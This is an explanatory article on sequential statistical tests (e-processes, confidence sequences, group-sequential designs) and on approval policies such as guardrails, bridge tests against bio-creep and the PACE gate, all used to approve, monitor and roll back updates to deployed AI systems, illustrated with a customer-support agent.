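# Monitoring updates to deployed AI systems with sequential tests, and withdrawing approved changes

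## Why repeated checking needs its own statistics

AI systems keep changing after release. Developers train new weights, rewrite the instructions that steer a model, connect new tools or edit the surrounding code, and some systems store memories or alter their own code as they run. Any such lasting change is an update. Someone approves each update on limited evidence, typically test-set results, and more evidence arrives once the updated system is in use. If that evidence shows harm, the people responsible can withdraw the approval, and engineers can then restore an earlier version (a rollback). Most textbook statistical tests assume that someone collects a fixed amount of data and looks at it once, but people monitoring a live system check repeatedly as data arrive. Sequential tests keep their error rates however often people check.

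One example is a customer-support agent, a language model that answers tickets, issues refunds and changes bookings. It follows a page of instructions that the support team revises every week. A revision goes live on Monday if it passes an approval gate, the rule that decides whether a candidate replaces the version in use. A reviewer then scores 20 of the agent's tasks as pass or fail each working day, for a total of 100 by Friday evening. Earlier versions failed about one task in ten, and the team wants to know whether the new one fails more often.

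A statistical test starts from a hypothesis, a statement about the world that data could contradict. The team's hypothesis is that the new version fails at most 10% of its tasks. The team can't observe the true failure rate directly. It has only 100 scores, and the number of failures among them varies by chance. If the true rate is exactly 10%, 100 independent tasks produce 16 or more failures about 4% of the time. A team that raises the alarm at 16 failures therefore accepts a 4% chance of a false alarm, a signal of harm when the update is acceptable. Statisticians usually cap this chance at 5% and write the cap as α. Under that cap, a larger sample size, meaning more scored tasks, makes the test more likely to detect a real deterioration. If the new instructions have doubled the failure rate to 20%, 100 tasks produce at least 16 failures about 87% of the time. With only 50 tasks, the team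 has to set the threshold at 10 failures to stay under the cap, and the test misses the same deterioration more than 40% of the time.

### Five looks instead of one

The 4% applies only if the team checks the results once, on Friday. Suppose instead that the team checks every evening, applies a 5% test to all the scores so far, and rolls back the first time the test comes out significant. Each evening's test has a false-alarm rate of 5% on its own, but a false alarm on any of the five evenings is now enough to make the team roll back a harmless version.

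Medical statisticians met this problem in clinical trials. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, trace it back through the work of Peter Armitage and his student McPherson, including their 1969 paper with B. C. Rowe. The figures usually quoted from that paper are false alarm rates of about 14% after five looks and 19% after ten. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, printed a table with the same values. The table assumes two-sided tests, normally distributed data and equally spaced looks, though Pocock added that other kinds of data and testing patterns give broadly similar results.

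A team might also test each day's batch on its own. The chance of at least one false alarm then grows faster. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a documentation page for software that tracks deployed AI systems, gives this chance as $1-(1-\alpha)^t$ after $t$ tests, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate of each test. The formula is exact when the batches are independent.

| Number of 5% tests | False-alarm chance, all data so far (Pocock) | False-alarm chance, separate batches (formula) |
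|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | nearly 100% |
| unlimited | 100% | 100% |

The middle column rises more slowly because Tuesday's test reuses Monday's scores, so the two results tend to agree. It still ends at 100% because the gap between observed and expected failures, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating as data accumulate and, given enough time, crosses any fixed threshold. The support team would be affected sooner. If all 52 updates in a year were harmless, testing only on Fridays would produce two or three false alarms, and testing every evening would produce about seven.

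Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, attribute the error to the stopping rule. A p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the hypothesis is true and the sample size is fixed in advance, the chance of a p-value below α is at most α. This guarantee does not cover a team that stops when the p-value first falls below α, because the sample size then depends on the data. The practice, long known as "sampling to a foregone conclusion", is common among people who mean no harm. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance.

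For a live AI system, the false-alarm rate should cover the whole monitoring period rather than each check separately. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, require that if the model's performance is still acceptable, the probability that the monitor *ever* raises an alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. They warn against dividing that 5% among all the checks, because doing so ignores the overlap between successive tests and makes the monitor needlessly slow.

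### A bet against the hypothesis

A better remedy is to treat testing as a betting game, as Ramdas and colleagues describe. A good strategy can reliably make money if the hypothesis is false, but no strategy can if it is true. Large winnings from betting against the hypothesis are therefore evidence against it.

For the support agent, suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays 2 if the next task fails or 8/9 if it passes. At a failure rate of exactly 10%, the average payout is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. At any lower failure rate, the average payout is below 1 and the gambler tends to lose. Each payout is the probability of that outcome at a 20% failure rate divided by its probability at a 10% failure rate, which is 0.2/0.1 for a failure and 0.8/0.9 for a pass. A likelihood ratio like this always makes a fair bet against the hypothesis in its denominator.

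The gambler starts with wealth 1 and stakes all of it on each task in turn. If the first five scores are pass, pass, fail, pass, fail, wealth runs 0.89, 0.79, 1.58, 1.40, 2.81. After $t$ tasks with $F$ failures it stands at

$$M_t = 2^F \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{t-F}.$$

If the hypothesis is true, this wealth has a property that does all the later work:

$$\mathbb{E}[M_t \mid \text{the first } t-1 \text{ scores}] \le M_{t-1}.$$

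On average, the gambler does not gain money from the next bet, whatever has happened so far. Mathematicians call a process with this property a supermartingale.

### Ville's inequality

Markov's inequality limits how rich luck alone is likely to make such a gambler at one moment fixed in advance. If a quantity $E$ is never negative and its average is at most 1, then $P(E \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. If $E$ reached 20 with a probability above 5%, those outcomes alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the average, and no negative values could bring it back down.

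Monitoring needs a statement about all moments at once. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved it in 1939. For a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1,

$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

To prove this, suppose the gambler quits at time $\tau$, when wealth first reaches $1/\alpha$ ($\tau$ is infinite if it never does). The gambler's wealth at time $n$ is then $M_{\min(n,\tau)}$. Each bet up to $\tau$ has no average gain, and wealth stays fixed afterward, so average wealth at any time $n$ is at most its starting value of 1. Because wealth is fixed after quitting, the gambler has at least $1/\alpha$ at time $n$ exactly when $\tau \le n$. Markov's inequality then gives $P(\tau \le n) \le \alpha$ for every $n$. As $n$ grows, this probability never decreases, and its limit is the probability that wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$, which is therefore also at most $\alpha$.

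The support team can now replace its nightly 5% test with a rule to raise the alarm when wealth reaches 20. A version that satisfies the hypothesis has at most a 5% chance of ever setting off the alarm, however long it stays in use and whether the team checks each evening, after every task or only when a customer complains.

This freedom makes the test somewhat less sensitive. If the true failure rate is 20%, wealth takes a little over 70 tasks on average to reach 20, and the alarm goes off by Friday's hundredth task about three times in four. The single Friday test caught the same problem 87% of the time, but never before Friday. Part of the lost sensitivity comes from how loose Ville's inequality can be. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that the inequality gives an upper bound, so the actual false-alarm probability may be well below α. One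 reason is overshoot, since wealth moves in jumps and usually lands above 20 rather than exactly on it. Ramdas and colleagues regard overshoot as a second-order effect in practice.

The choice of bet affects speed much more. The payouts above suit a failure rate of 20%. If the true rate is 12%, the hypothesis is false, but this gambler's wealth tends to shrink because the stake is too large for so small an edge. Wealth tends to grow only when the true rate is above about 14.5%. Even a gambler who knew the true rate and bet accordingly would need around 1,400 tasks to reach 20, so small harms are slow to prove under any bet. Since nobody knows the true rate in advance, practitioners either adjust the stake as they go, using only past scores, or divide the initial wealth among several bets. Both methods preserve the false-alarm guarantee. The bet to avoid is a ticket that pays 10 on a failure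 and nothing on a pass. It is also fair at 10%, but a single pass takes all the gambler's money, leaving nothing to bet on later tasks.

### E-processes and confidence sequences

The wealth $M_t$ is the simplest case of an e-process. A nonnegative process $E_t$ is an e-process for a hypothesis if

$$\mathbb{E}[E_\tau] \le 1$$

for every stopping time $\tau$ and for every probability distribution that the hypothesis allows. A stopping time is any rule that decides from the data so far whether to stop now. Ville's inequality carries over: an e-process reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most α if the hypothesis is true. For some very broad hypotheses no single betting game can make money even when the hypothesis is false. The analyst can then run a separate game against each distribution in the hypothesis and report the wealth of the poorest gambler, which is an e-process though not in general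 a supermartingale. Usage varies a little. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) reserves the word for supermartingales, and applies it to a deployed classifier whose predicted probabilities ought to match observed frequencies.

With an e-process, the analyst also doesn't need to know how the data collector decided to stop. Ramdas and Wang illustrate this with eight coin tosses, seven of them heads: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. If the plan was to toss eight times, the p-value against a fair coin is 0.035. If the plan was to toss until five heads came in a row, it is 0.078, so the same tosses are significant at the usual 0.05 threshold only under the first plan. A gambler who bets throughout on 80% heads multiplies the starting stake by 1.6⁷ × 0.4 ≈ 10.7 under either plan. The collector still may not drop the first few tosses or report only the best of several runs, and no method that uses only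 the reported data can correct for that.

Often the team wants an estimate as well as an alarm. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$, one for each sample size, with

$$P(\theta \in C_t \text{ for all } t) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where θ is the true value, here the failure rate. An ordinary confidence interval offers this probability at one sample size fixed in advance. To build the sequence, let one gambler bet against each possible value: one against a failure rate of exactly 1%, another against 2%, and so on through the whole range. After each task, $C_t$ keeps every value whose gambler still holds less than $1/\alpha$. Exactly one of these gamblers is betting against the truth. The sequence leaves out the true value only if that one gambler reaches $1/\alpha$, and by Ville's inequality this happens with probability at most α. The other gamblers are betting against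 false values and may get as rich as they like, so the large number of tests needs no correction.

Suppose the agent has failed 12 of its first 100 tasks, and every gambler has spread the initial stake evenly over all alternative failure rates. The 95% confidence sequence then runs from 4.0% to 25.4%, while a standard exact 95% interval for the same data runs from 6.4% to 20.0%. The confidence sequence is wider because it has to remain valid on whichever day the team reads it and acts on it.

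### Designs that plan the looks

Clinical trials mostly used a different method, the group-sequential design, which allows several planned looks at the data and makes each test stricter to compensate. In Pocock's version, five equally spaced looks at a level of 1.58% give an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, and ten looks need 1.06%. He applied the five-look rule to a lymphoma trial that compared two drug combinations. At the fifth analysis the p-value was below 0.05 but above 0.0158, so the difference would have been significant in a single test but remained, in his words, "interesting but inconclusive". Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that is very strict at the first looks and becomes less strict towards the end. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets out both methods for equally spaced looks. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David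 DeMets made the timing of looks more flexible with a function that allocates the 5% gradually as data come in, though the trial still works towards a planned total amount of data.

When people keep to the plan, these designs leave less of the 5% unused than an e-process does, because they guard only against the planned looks. A support team that scores exactly 100 tasks a week and tests every evening could reasonably use Pocock's five-look rule. The rule's guarantee no longer holds if someone adds an unplanned look after a bad phone call or runs a version for a second week because its results were borderline, and teams that run live systems often do both.

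Sequential testing can save data too. Ramdas and Wang compare a fair coin with one that lands heads 60% of the time, allowing a 5% error rate in each direction. The best test with a fixed sample needs 280 tosses. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test recalculates the likelihood ratio after every toss, rejecting fairness if the ratio reaches 20 and accepting it if the ratio falls to 0.05. By Wald's approximation, it needs about 140 tosses on average, although a single run may take much longer.

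The parts of this theory were developed decades apart. Ville introduced his betting processes in 1939 to expose flaws in Richard von Mises's account of probability, and had no interest in statistical testing. Wald founded sequential analysis in the 1940s for wartime quality control, while Alan Turing independently developed a similar method at Bletchley Park. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, Wald's test never became widely used in clinical trials, possibly because investigators feared that it would continue without a decision when the true effect lay between the two hypotheses. In the late 1960s, Herbert Robbins and Donald Darling developed confidence sequences and tests with no planned end. Few researchers worked on these methods until about 2017. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups published closely related work under different names,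 and they agreed on the term "e-value" in a video call in 2020.

### The condition on each new score

The proof of Ville's inequality used one fact about the support agent. Write $X_t = 1$ if task $t$ fails and $X_t = 0$ if it passes. If the hypothesis is true, then for every $t$

$$\mathbb{E}[X_t \mid \text{everything observed before task } t] \le 0.10.$$

The left-hand side is the mean of the next score, given the past. The condition requires that the chance of failure on the next task be at most 10%, whatever the earlier scores were and whatever else the gambler can see before betting. The tasks do not have to be independent or equally difficult.

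Ordinary events can break this condition. A payment outage on Wednesday may bring in a run of tickets that any version would fail half the time, and a gambler who notices the outage can profit by betting on failures even though the instructions are not at fault. A reviewer who scores the angriest customers first has the same effect. If a reviewer is lenient, the condition may hold for the scores while the service gets worse. A team that can tolerate bad days as long as the average so far stays under 10% needs a weaker hypothesis than the one above, and the simple product of bets is not valid for it. Podkopaev and Ramdas make this distinction for deployed models, and use a different family of time-uniform bounds when the mean may drift.

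## Defining what still counts as acceptable

To hypothesise that the new instructions fail at most 10% of tasks, the support team had to decide which outcome to count, over which tasks, against what comparator and with how much tolerance. It also needs a list of other measures that must not get worse even if the failure rate improves. The team should write all of this down before it has any scores for the new version. Someone who has seen the scores can often find a definition under which a favourite update passes, and a test's stated error rate does not account for that search.

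The choice of measure matters because a pass-or-fail score gives a wrongly refused refund of $5 the same weight as one of $5,000. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, asks for a scoring rule, a task population, a way of aggregating scores and a preferred direction for every measure. Lonkar also warns that test cases from a single user session are not independent, so a team that treats them as independent will overstate how much it knows. For the support agent, the success rate (the share of tasks that pass) is easier to work with than the failure rate because higher is better. Earlier versions have a success rate of 90%.

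An agent's 90% success rate is an average over a particular mix of tasks. If the agent succeeds at 95% of refunds and 80% of booking changes, it scores 90% when refunds are twice as common as booking changes and 87.5% when the two are equally common, even though the agent hasn't changed. So the team has to specify the mix it cares about and sample from it. For medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends test data that represent the intended patients and settings and generally come from different sites than the training data.

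### Comparator and margin

An absolute limit such as 90% requires scores from the new version only, but a week of hard tickets can push a harmless version below it. If the team runs the new version and the incumbent on the same tickets, the difficulty affects both and largely cancels. However, the incumbent changes with every approval, so this comparison can't reveal a slow decline. Comparing against a fixed reference version avoids this problem, but the team has to keep an old system working. Lonkar uses both comparisons, requiring an update to beat the incumbent on at least one primary objective and perform about as well as a fixed reference, or better, on every protected capability.

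US law has a fixed reference of this kind. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get a plan of future changes approved in advance and then make those changes without a new application for each. Another manufacturer may later seek clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to the first manufacturer's. According to the December 2024 text of the guidance, the second manufacturer must compare its device with the version that preceded any changes made under the plan.

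The margin of acceptable change is a judgement about harm and can't be derived from statistics. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* lists this margin among the gaps in knowledge. Lonkar asks for two numbers, the smallest improvement worth having and the largest tolerable loss.

A team can at least calculate how many scored tasks a given margin requires. Suppose it wants to show that an update loses less than the margin, with a 5% chance of approving an update that loses exactly that much and an 80% chance of approving one that matches the incumbent. With success rates near 90% and separate tasks for each version, it needs about 450 scored tasks per version for a margin of 5 percentage points, 2,800 for 2 points and 11,000 for 1 point. Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks, so a team short of reviewers will be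 tempted to widen it. Updates that lose almost the whole margin can then pass, so the team should be willing to defend a loss of that size to its customers.

### Measures that a gain may not offset

An update can improve one thing at the expense of another. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify handles this in its A/B tests, experiments that split users at random between two versions of a product. In their example, a change should increase the minutes of music that people play, and podcast minutes serve as a guardrail, a measure that may not fall by more than a set margin. Spotify's rule is to release a change only if

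- at least one target measure improves significantly,
- the data show that every guardrail is within its margin,
- no measure declines significantly, and
- no check on the experiment itself fails, such as whether the traffic split came out as planned.

The usual alternative is a single weighted score that combines all the measures. It simplifies decisions, but it also lets gains on one measure offset losses on another, so faster replies from the support agent could make up for wrong refunds. Schultzberg and colleagues add that agreeing on such a score takes long research, and that one score may not suit a large and varied business. Lonkar keeps some requirements out of the statistics. Limits on tools and data access, for example, are pass-or-fail checks, and no task score makes up for failing one.

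Each added guardrail makes a good update harder to approve. If ten independent guardrails each have an 80% chance of passing when the update is harmless, all ten pass only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. To keep an 80% chance overall with ten guardrails and one target measure, Schultzberg and colleagues would plan each test for a 98.2% chance of passing, which takes a little over twice as much data per test. Each guardrail test's false-approval rate needs no such correction, because every guardrail has to pass and adding one gives a bad update another chance to fail.

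### Opposite hypotheses for approval and withdrawal

Let Δ be an update's true success rate minus its comparator's, and let ε be the margin. A test can only produce evidence against a hypothesis, so the team has to choose a hypothesis that, if rejected, would justify the action it is considering.

| Decision | Hypothesis to refute | What refuting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Approve as an improvement | Δ ≤ 0, "the change is no better" | The update is better |
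| Approve as a neutral change | Δ ≤ −ε, "the loss reaches the margin" | Any loss is smaller than the margin |
| Withdraw approval | Δ ≥ −ε, "the change is acceptable" | The loss exceeds the margin |

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses "the change is no better than its comparator" as the hypothesis for approving changes to self-improving systems. A harm monitor starts from the hypothesis that the update is acceptable. With a margin of 3 points, an update that is truly 2 points worse satisfies both hypotheses, so no amount of data would properly refute either.

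The undecided region is wider when data is limited. The next table assumes a comparator at 90%, a margin of 3 points, separate tasks for each version, and a single one-sided 5% test for each hypothesis.

| Scored tasks per version | Data refute "no better" if the observed change is above | Data refute "acceptable" if the observed change is below |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | +3.1 points | −6.3 points |
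| 2,000 | +1.6 points | −4.7 points |
| 20,000 | +0.5 points | −3.5 points |
| unlimited | 0 | −3 points |

Tests that stay valid under continuous checking leave an even wider range of inconclusive results. Within that range, a version keeps its current status. For example, a loss of 2 points over 2,000 tasks per version would keep a candidate out of use but leave a live update in use. Lonkar recommends logging such results as inconclusive rather than as rejections, and allows extra sampling only if the team planned for it or uses a sequentially valid test.

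Some changes aren't meant to improve the success rate. For example, a team may switch to a cheaper model and hope that customers notice nothing. To approve the switch, it would try to refute Δ ≤ −ε, so the gate and the monitor have the same boundary and the undecided region shrinks towards a single point as data accumulate. With 2,000 tasks per version and a 3-point margin, the change passes if the observed loss is below about 1.3 points. A version that is truly 1 point worse passes nearly two times in three, and approving it is correct because the team has defined a loss of less than 3 points as acceptable.

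Spotify's test for significant declines uses Δ ≥ 0 as its null hypothesis. With enough data, it flags any loss, even one that the guardrail margin allows. A team that used this test to decide withdrawals would eventually roll back updates for a loss of a tenth of a point.

### Bio-creep

Correct approvals can still add up to a large loss. If each update may score up to 1 point lower than its predecessor, ten updates can take the support agent from 90% to 80% without any statistical error, because each is compared only with the version just before it. If all ten were compared with the original version instead, using the same 1-point margin, correct approvals would limit the total loss to 1 point.

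Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for the gradual decline in effectiveness that can occur when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) looked for approval policies that prevent the same problem in software. They argue that the risk is greater there because developers can change software quickly and cheaply and can adapt each proposed change to earlier results.

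Their simulated software sorts patients into two classes. They measured its sensitivity (the share of people with the condition that it detects) and its specificity (the share of people without it that it clears). A new model is acceptable if it loses no more than 5 points on either measure and improves at least one. Feng and colleagues compared six policies:

- *Fixed* keeps the original model.
- *Blind* approves everything.
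- *Reset* tests each proposal against the last approved model.
- *Baseline* tests each proposal against the original model.
- *aACP-BAC* limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- *aACP-BABR* limits bad approvals relative to proven improvements.

An approval is bad if the new model is an unacceptable replacement for any model approved before it. Under aACP-BAC (aACP stands for "automatic algorithmic change protocol"), a candidate therefore has to pass a test against each of those earlier models, starting with the oldest, and may be tested several times as patient data accumulate. The protocol keeps the expected number of bad approvals at or below 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Each test uses part of that allowance, which becomes available again once the test has left the window. Because the limit applies to each window separately, it would still permit two or three bad approvals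 on average over 200 steps.

Under aACP-BABR, an approved model that also proves better than the current benchmark becomes the new benchmark. The policy limits the ratio of expected bad approvals to one plus the expected number of new benchmarks, so a developer who is expected to set more benchmarks is allowed more bad approvals. Feng and colleagues chose not to divide by the number of approvals, because a developer could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two models that are acceptable replacements for each other.

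Each simulation was run 50 times. In the slow-decline setting, every proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Each proposal was acceptable by the definition, but every two approvals lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In the mixed setting, proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten steps. In the large-gains setting, every proposal was 4 points better than the current model on both measures. The table gives specificity, and sensitivity was within half a point of it throughout. The counts of approved models include the original.

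| Policy | Slow decline: final specificity | Slow decline: models approved | Mixed: final specificity | Mixed: models approved | Large gains: average specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.7% | 1.0 | 69.7% | 1.0 | 68.2% |
| Blind | uninformative | – | 71.2% | 99.0 | 79.0% |
| Reset | 71.9% | 9.9 | 80.1% | 3.7 | 77.0% |
| Baseline | 77.8% | 2.2 | 74.9% | 43.4 | 77.8% |
| aACP-BAC | 78.1% | 2.0 | 79.9% | 2.9 | 75.3% |
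| aACP-BABR | 78.2% | 1.9 | 79.9% | 2.9 | 75.7% |

Reset lost about 7 points on both measures in the slow decline, which is bio-creep as predicted. Baseline prevented that, but its fixed reference protects only the original level of performance, not later gains. It did badly in the mixed setting because the original model was weak, so almost any later model could pass the test against it and replace a much better one.

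The two error-controlling policies avoided both problems, at the cost of slower progress when the proposals were good. In the large-gains setting, aACP-BAC averaged 1.7 points less than Reset and 3.7 points less than Blind over the run, although all the policies that allowed updates finished within a fraction of a point of one another. (The article's text puts the final gap between aACP-BABR and Reset at 4%, which its own results table does not support.)

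These are simulations, mostly with a patient population that never changes. Feng and colleagues also ran one where the ranking of models shifted over time, so that a model that was worse on average looked better at times. By the end, aACP-BAC was about 14 points below the original model, and its average over the run was more than 2 points lower. They recommend checking that the rankings are reasonably stable before using either policy. They also doubt that a fully automatic policy can control errors indefinitely and still approve good changes quickly, and suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years.

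### Replacing the reference

Baseline's result in the mixed setting is a reason to replace an old reference from time to time. But if the team just makes the current version the new reference, bio-creep starts again, more slowly. Lonkar's solution is a bridge test, in which the team compares the proposed reference with the one it would replace and switches only if the loss is within a tolerance fixed in advance.

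The total loss then has a limit. Let $Q(A)$ be the true average score of version $A$ on one protected measure. Let $A^{(0)}$ be the original reference and $A^{(K)}$ the current one, after $K$ replacements. The difference between a version in use and the original reference splits into steps:

$$Q(A)-Q(A^{(0)}) = \left[Q(A)-Q(A^{(K)})\right] + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[Q(A^{(k+1)})-Q(A^{(k)})\right].$$

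The intermediate references cancel, since each one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Approval requires the first bracket to be at least $-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the current margin. The bridge test at replacement $k$ requires the corresponding term in the sum to be at least $-\rho_k$, where $\rho_k$ is its tolerance. Adding these inequalities gives

$$Q(A)-Q(A^{(0)}) \ge -\left(\epsilon + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\rho_k\right).$$

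Suppose the support team has replaced its reference three times, with tolerances of 1, 1 and 0.5 points, and now uses a margin of 2 points. The version in use can be at most 2 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 points below the original reference. If that reference succeeded at 90% of tasks, the floor is 85.5%, however many updates the team has approved. If the team instead compared each update with its predecessor, using the same 2-point margin, three updates could lose 6 points. The team could also set every bridge tolerance to zero, which would require showing that each new reference is at least as good as the old one. The limit would then stay at 2 points however often the reference changed.

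The algebra is exact, but the inequalities come from tests that can be wrong. Lonkar gives all the approval and bridge tests a shared error budget α and requires fresh data for each, so the bound holds with probability at least 1 − α. The bound applies to scores under a trusted evaluation procedure, because the everyday evaluator may be biased. Lonkar has not tried the scheme on a real agent.

Every comparison must also use the same measure and distribution of tasks, or the intermediate terms no longer cancel. Suppose the first replacement matched the original on refunds but was 10 points worse on booking changes. When booking changes made up a tenth of the tickets, the overall loss was 1 point and the replacement passed. If they later grow to half of all tickets, the loss rises to 5 points, but the team's records still list it as 1. The team would have to rerun the old references on the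 new mix, which it can do only if it has kept them working.

Medical device rules also allow the reference to change after a review. RAPS (2024) reported that a device modified under an approved plan can serve as the comparator for other devices once the FDA has cleared the modified version in a later submission.

### Certifying a version or a procedure

All these comparisons involve frozen versions. Some systems produce new versions automatically, and a team may want to approve the training procedure once instead of testing each version. Wu and colleagues distinguish approving a version from approving a procedure by what counts as one observation. For a frozen version, an observation is the difference between the candidate's and the incumbent's scores on a newly sampled task. For a training procedure, it is the difference in scores between a fresh run of the new procedure and a fresh run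 of the old one.

Suppose the support agent rewrites its own instructions every night. A reviewer who scores Tuesday's instructions on 3,000 tasks learns a lot about those instructions but gets only one observation of the rewriting procedure. To certify the procedure, the team would have to run it many times and score each result.

Even then, the certificate covers only the average run. If nine rewrites in ten gain 2 points and the tenth loses 8, the procedure gains 1 point on average and qualifies as an improvement, but it also puts a seriously worse version into use about three times a month. Individual versions therefore still need testing after the procedure is approved. FDA guidance recommends that a plan for future changes describe how the manufacturer will develop and validate them. Lonkar applies the same reasoning to trial releases. An agent that keeps changing itself during the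 trial is no longer the version that passed the tests, so each new version needs its own approval unless a separate method covers continuous learning.

### Averages and subgroups

An average over tasks can hide harm in the same way. Suppose 5% of the support agent's tickets are in Spanish. An update raises the success rate on all other tickets from 90% to 92% but lowers it on Spanish tickets from 90% to 60%. The overall rate rises to 90.4%, so with enough data the update would pass as an improvement, even though it fails on four times as many Spanish tickets as before.

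The remedy is to make the success rate on Spanish tickets a protected measure with its own margin. Feng and colleagues note that developers can guarantee a minimum accuracy for every subgroup by measuring performance separately in each. A 5-point margin calls for about 450 Spanish tickets per version, but a random sample of 2,000 tickets contains only about 100. The team would have to score some 9,000 tickets per version or sample Spanish tickets at a higher rate. Each additional subgroup, like each additional guardrail, also makes a harmless update more likely to fail a check by chance. The team therefore has to decide in advance which groups to protect. If it searches through dozens of groups afterwards, it will probably find one with alarming results even when the update has harmed nobody.

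## Approving a change before it goes live

Once the support team has written down its measures and margins, it needs a rule for approving changes. The obvious rule is to test each new page of instructions on the same 40 old tickets and adopt it if it scores higher than the current page. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes this as the near-universal rule among self-evolving agents, which are systems that rewrite their own prompts, skills or code.

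A score on 40 tickets is noisy. If both versions have a true success rate of 90% and fail independently, the candidate scores higher about 42% of the time. A team that tries 20 useless edits will approve eight or nine of them on average. An edit that lowers the true success rate to 85% still scores higher about one time in five. Each approved edit then becomes the starting point for the next, so the mistakes stay in the system.

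Reusing the same tickets makes this worse. The person or model writing the next edit may know which tickets the last version failed. An instruction that deals with those tickets raises the score but may do nothing for new ones. ZayxShawn argues that a larger test set only delays the problem, because noise shrinks with the square root of the set's size while the number of comparisons keeps growing. Using fresh tickets for every candidate would solve the problem, but someone has to label them.

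### A paired betting test

ZayxShawn's gate, PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation), bets on single tasks instead of comparing totals. The candidate and the incumbent attempt the same task, and the test drops ties, where both pass or both fail. A task counts as a win if only the candidate passes and as a loss if only the incumbent passes. When the candidate is no better, a win is no more likely than a loss. PACE starts with a wealth of 1 and always bets half of its current wealth on a win, so each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each loss multiplies it by 0.5.

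The gate approves the candidate as soon as wealth reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of reaching that level. If the tasks run out first, the incumbent stays. Seven straight wins bring wealth to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so approval takes at least eight wins. With one loss, approval takes at least ten wins, and with two losses, at least eleven.

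This test is demanding for the support agent. A candidate can only win on tickets that the incumbent fails, and the incumbent fails about four in 40. Even a flawless candidate would usually end with wealth of about 5 and be rejected. It would need 80 tickets on average to get eight wins, and an ordinary improvement would need far more. Wealth also tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the tasks that aren't ties, so a candidate with a smaller real advantage will usually not be approved.

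ZayxShawn tested the gate on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models solved school mathematics problems under an editable system prompt, and a separate model proposed one edit to that prompt per round. The gate used 40 problems, and another 120 served only to measure the result. An approval counted as false if accuracy on those 120 did not rise.

ZayxShawn used two settings. In the first, run with five random seeds, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so that one proposal, to remove that instruction, was known to be a large improvement. In the second, run with three seeds, the models sampled their answers at random, which made scores fluctuate, and no large improvement was available.

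| Setting and model | "Keep if higher": approvals per run | False approvals | Change in accuracy | PACE: approvals per run | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted gain, 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points | 1.0 | +57 points |
| Planted gain, 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points | 1.0 | +74 points |
| Noise only, 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points | 0.3 | 0 |
| Noise only, 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points | 0.3 | −1 point |
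| Noise only, 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

PACE approved only the planted improvement in every run of the first setting, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped early. The damage from the simple rule is less certain than its number of false approvals. The 3-point loss at 1.5B has a standard deviation of 7 points across seeds, and the 20-point gap at 3B is also within the noise of five runs. PACE made only five approvals per model, so although all were correct, its true share of false approvals could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence.

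A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE in the first setting and about as well in the second. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from pairing and a strict threshold, while betting adds the freedom to stop early. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller gain of about 18 points, PACE captured only 14 on average because it was stricter. The simple rule captured all 18, but 17% of its approvals were harmful.

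### What the 5% covers

PACE's guarantee applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, as ZayxShawn states. Over 50 useless candidates, it allows an average of 2.5 false approvals. The real number may be much lower. If only ten of the 40 tasks produce a win or a loss, wealth can reach 20 only if the first eight are all wins, which has a 1 in 256 chance of happening for an equally good candidate. A small test set therefore makes every approval harder to get, including false ones.

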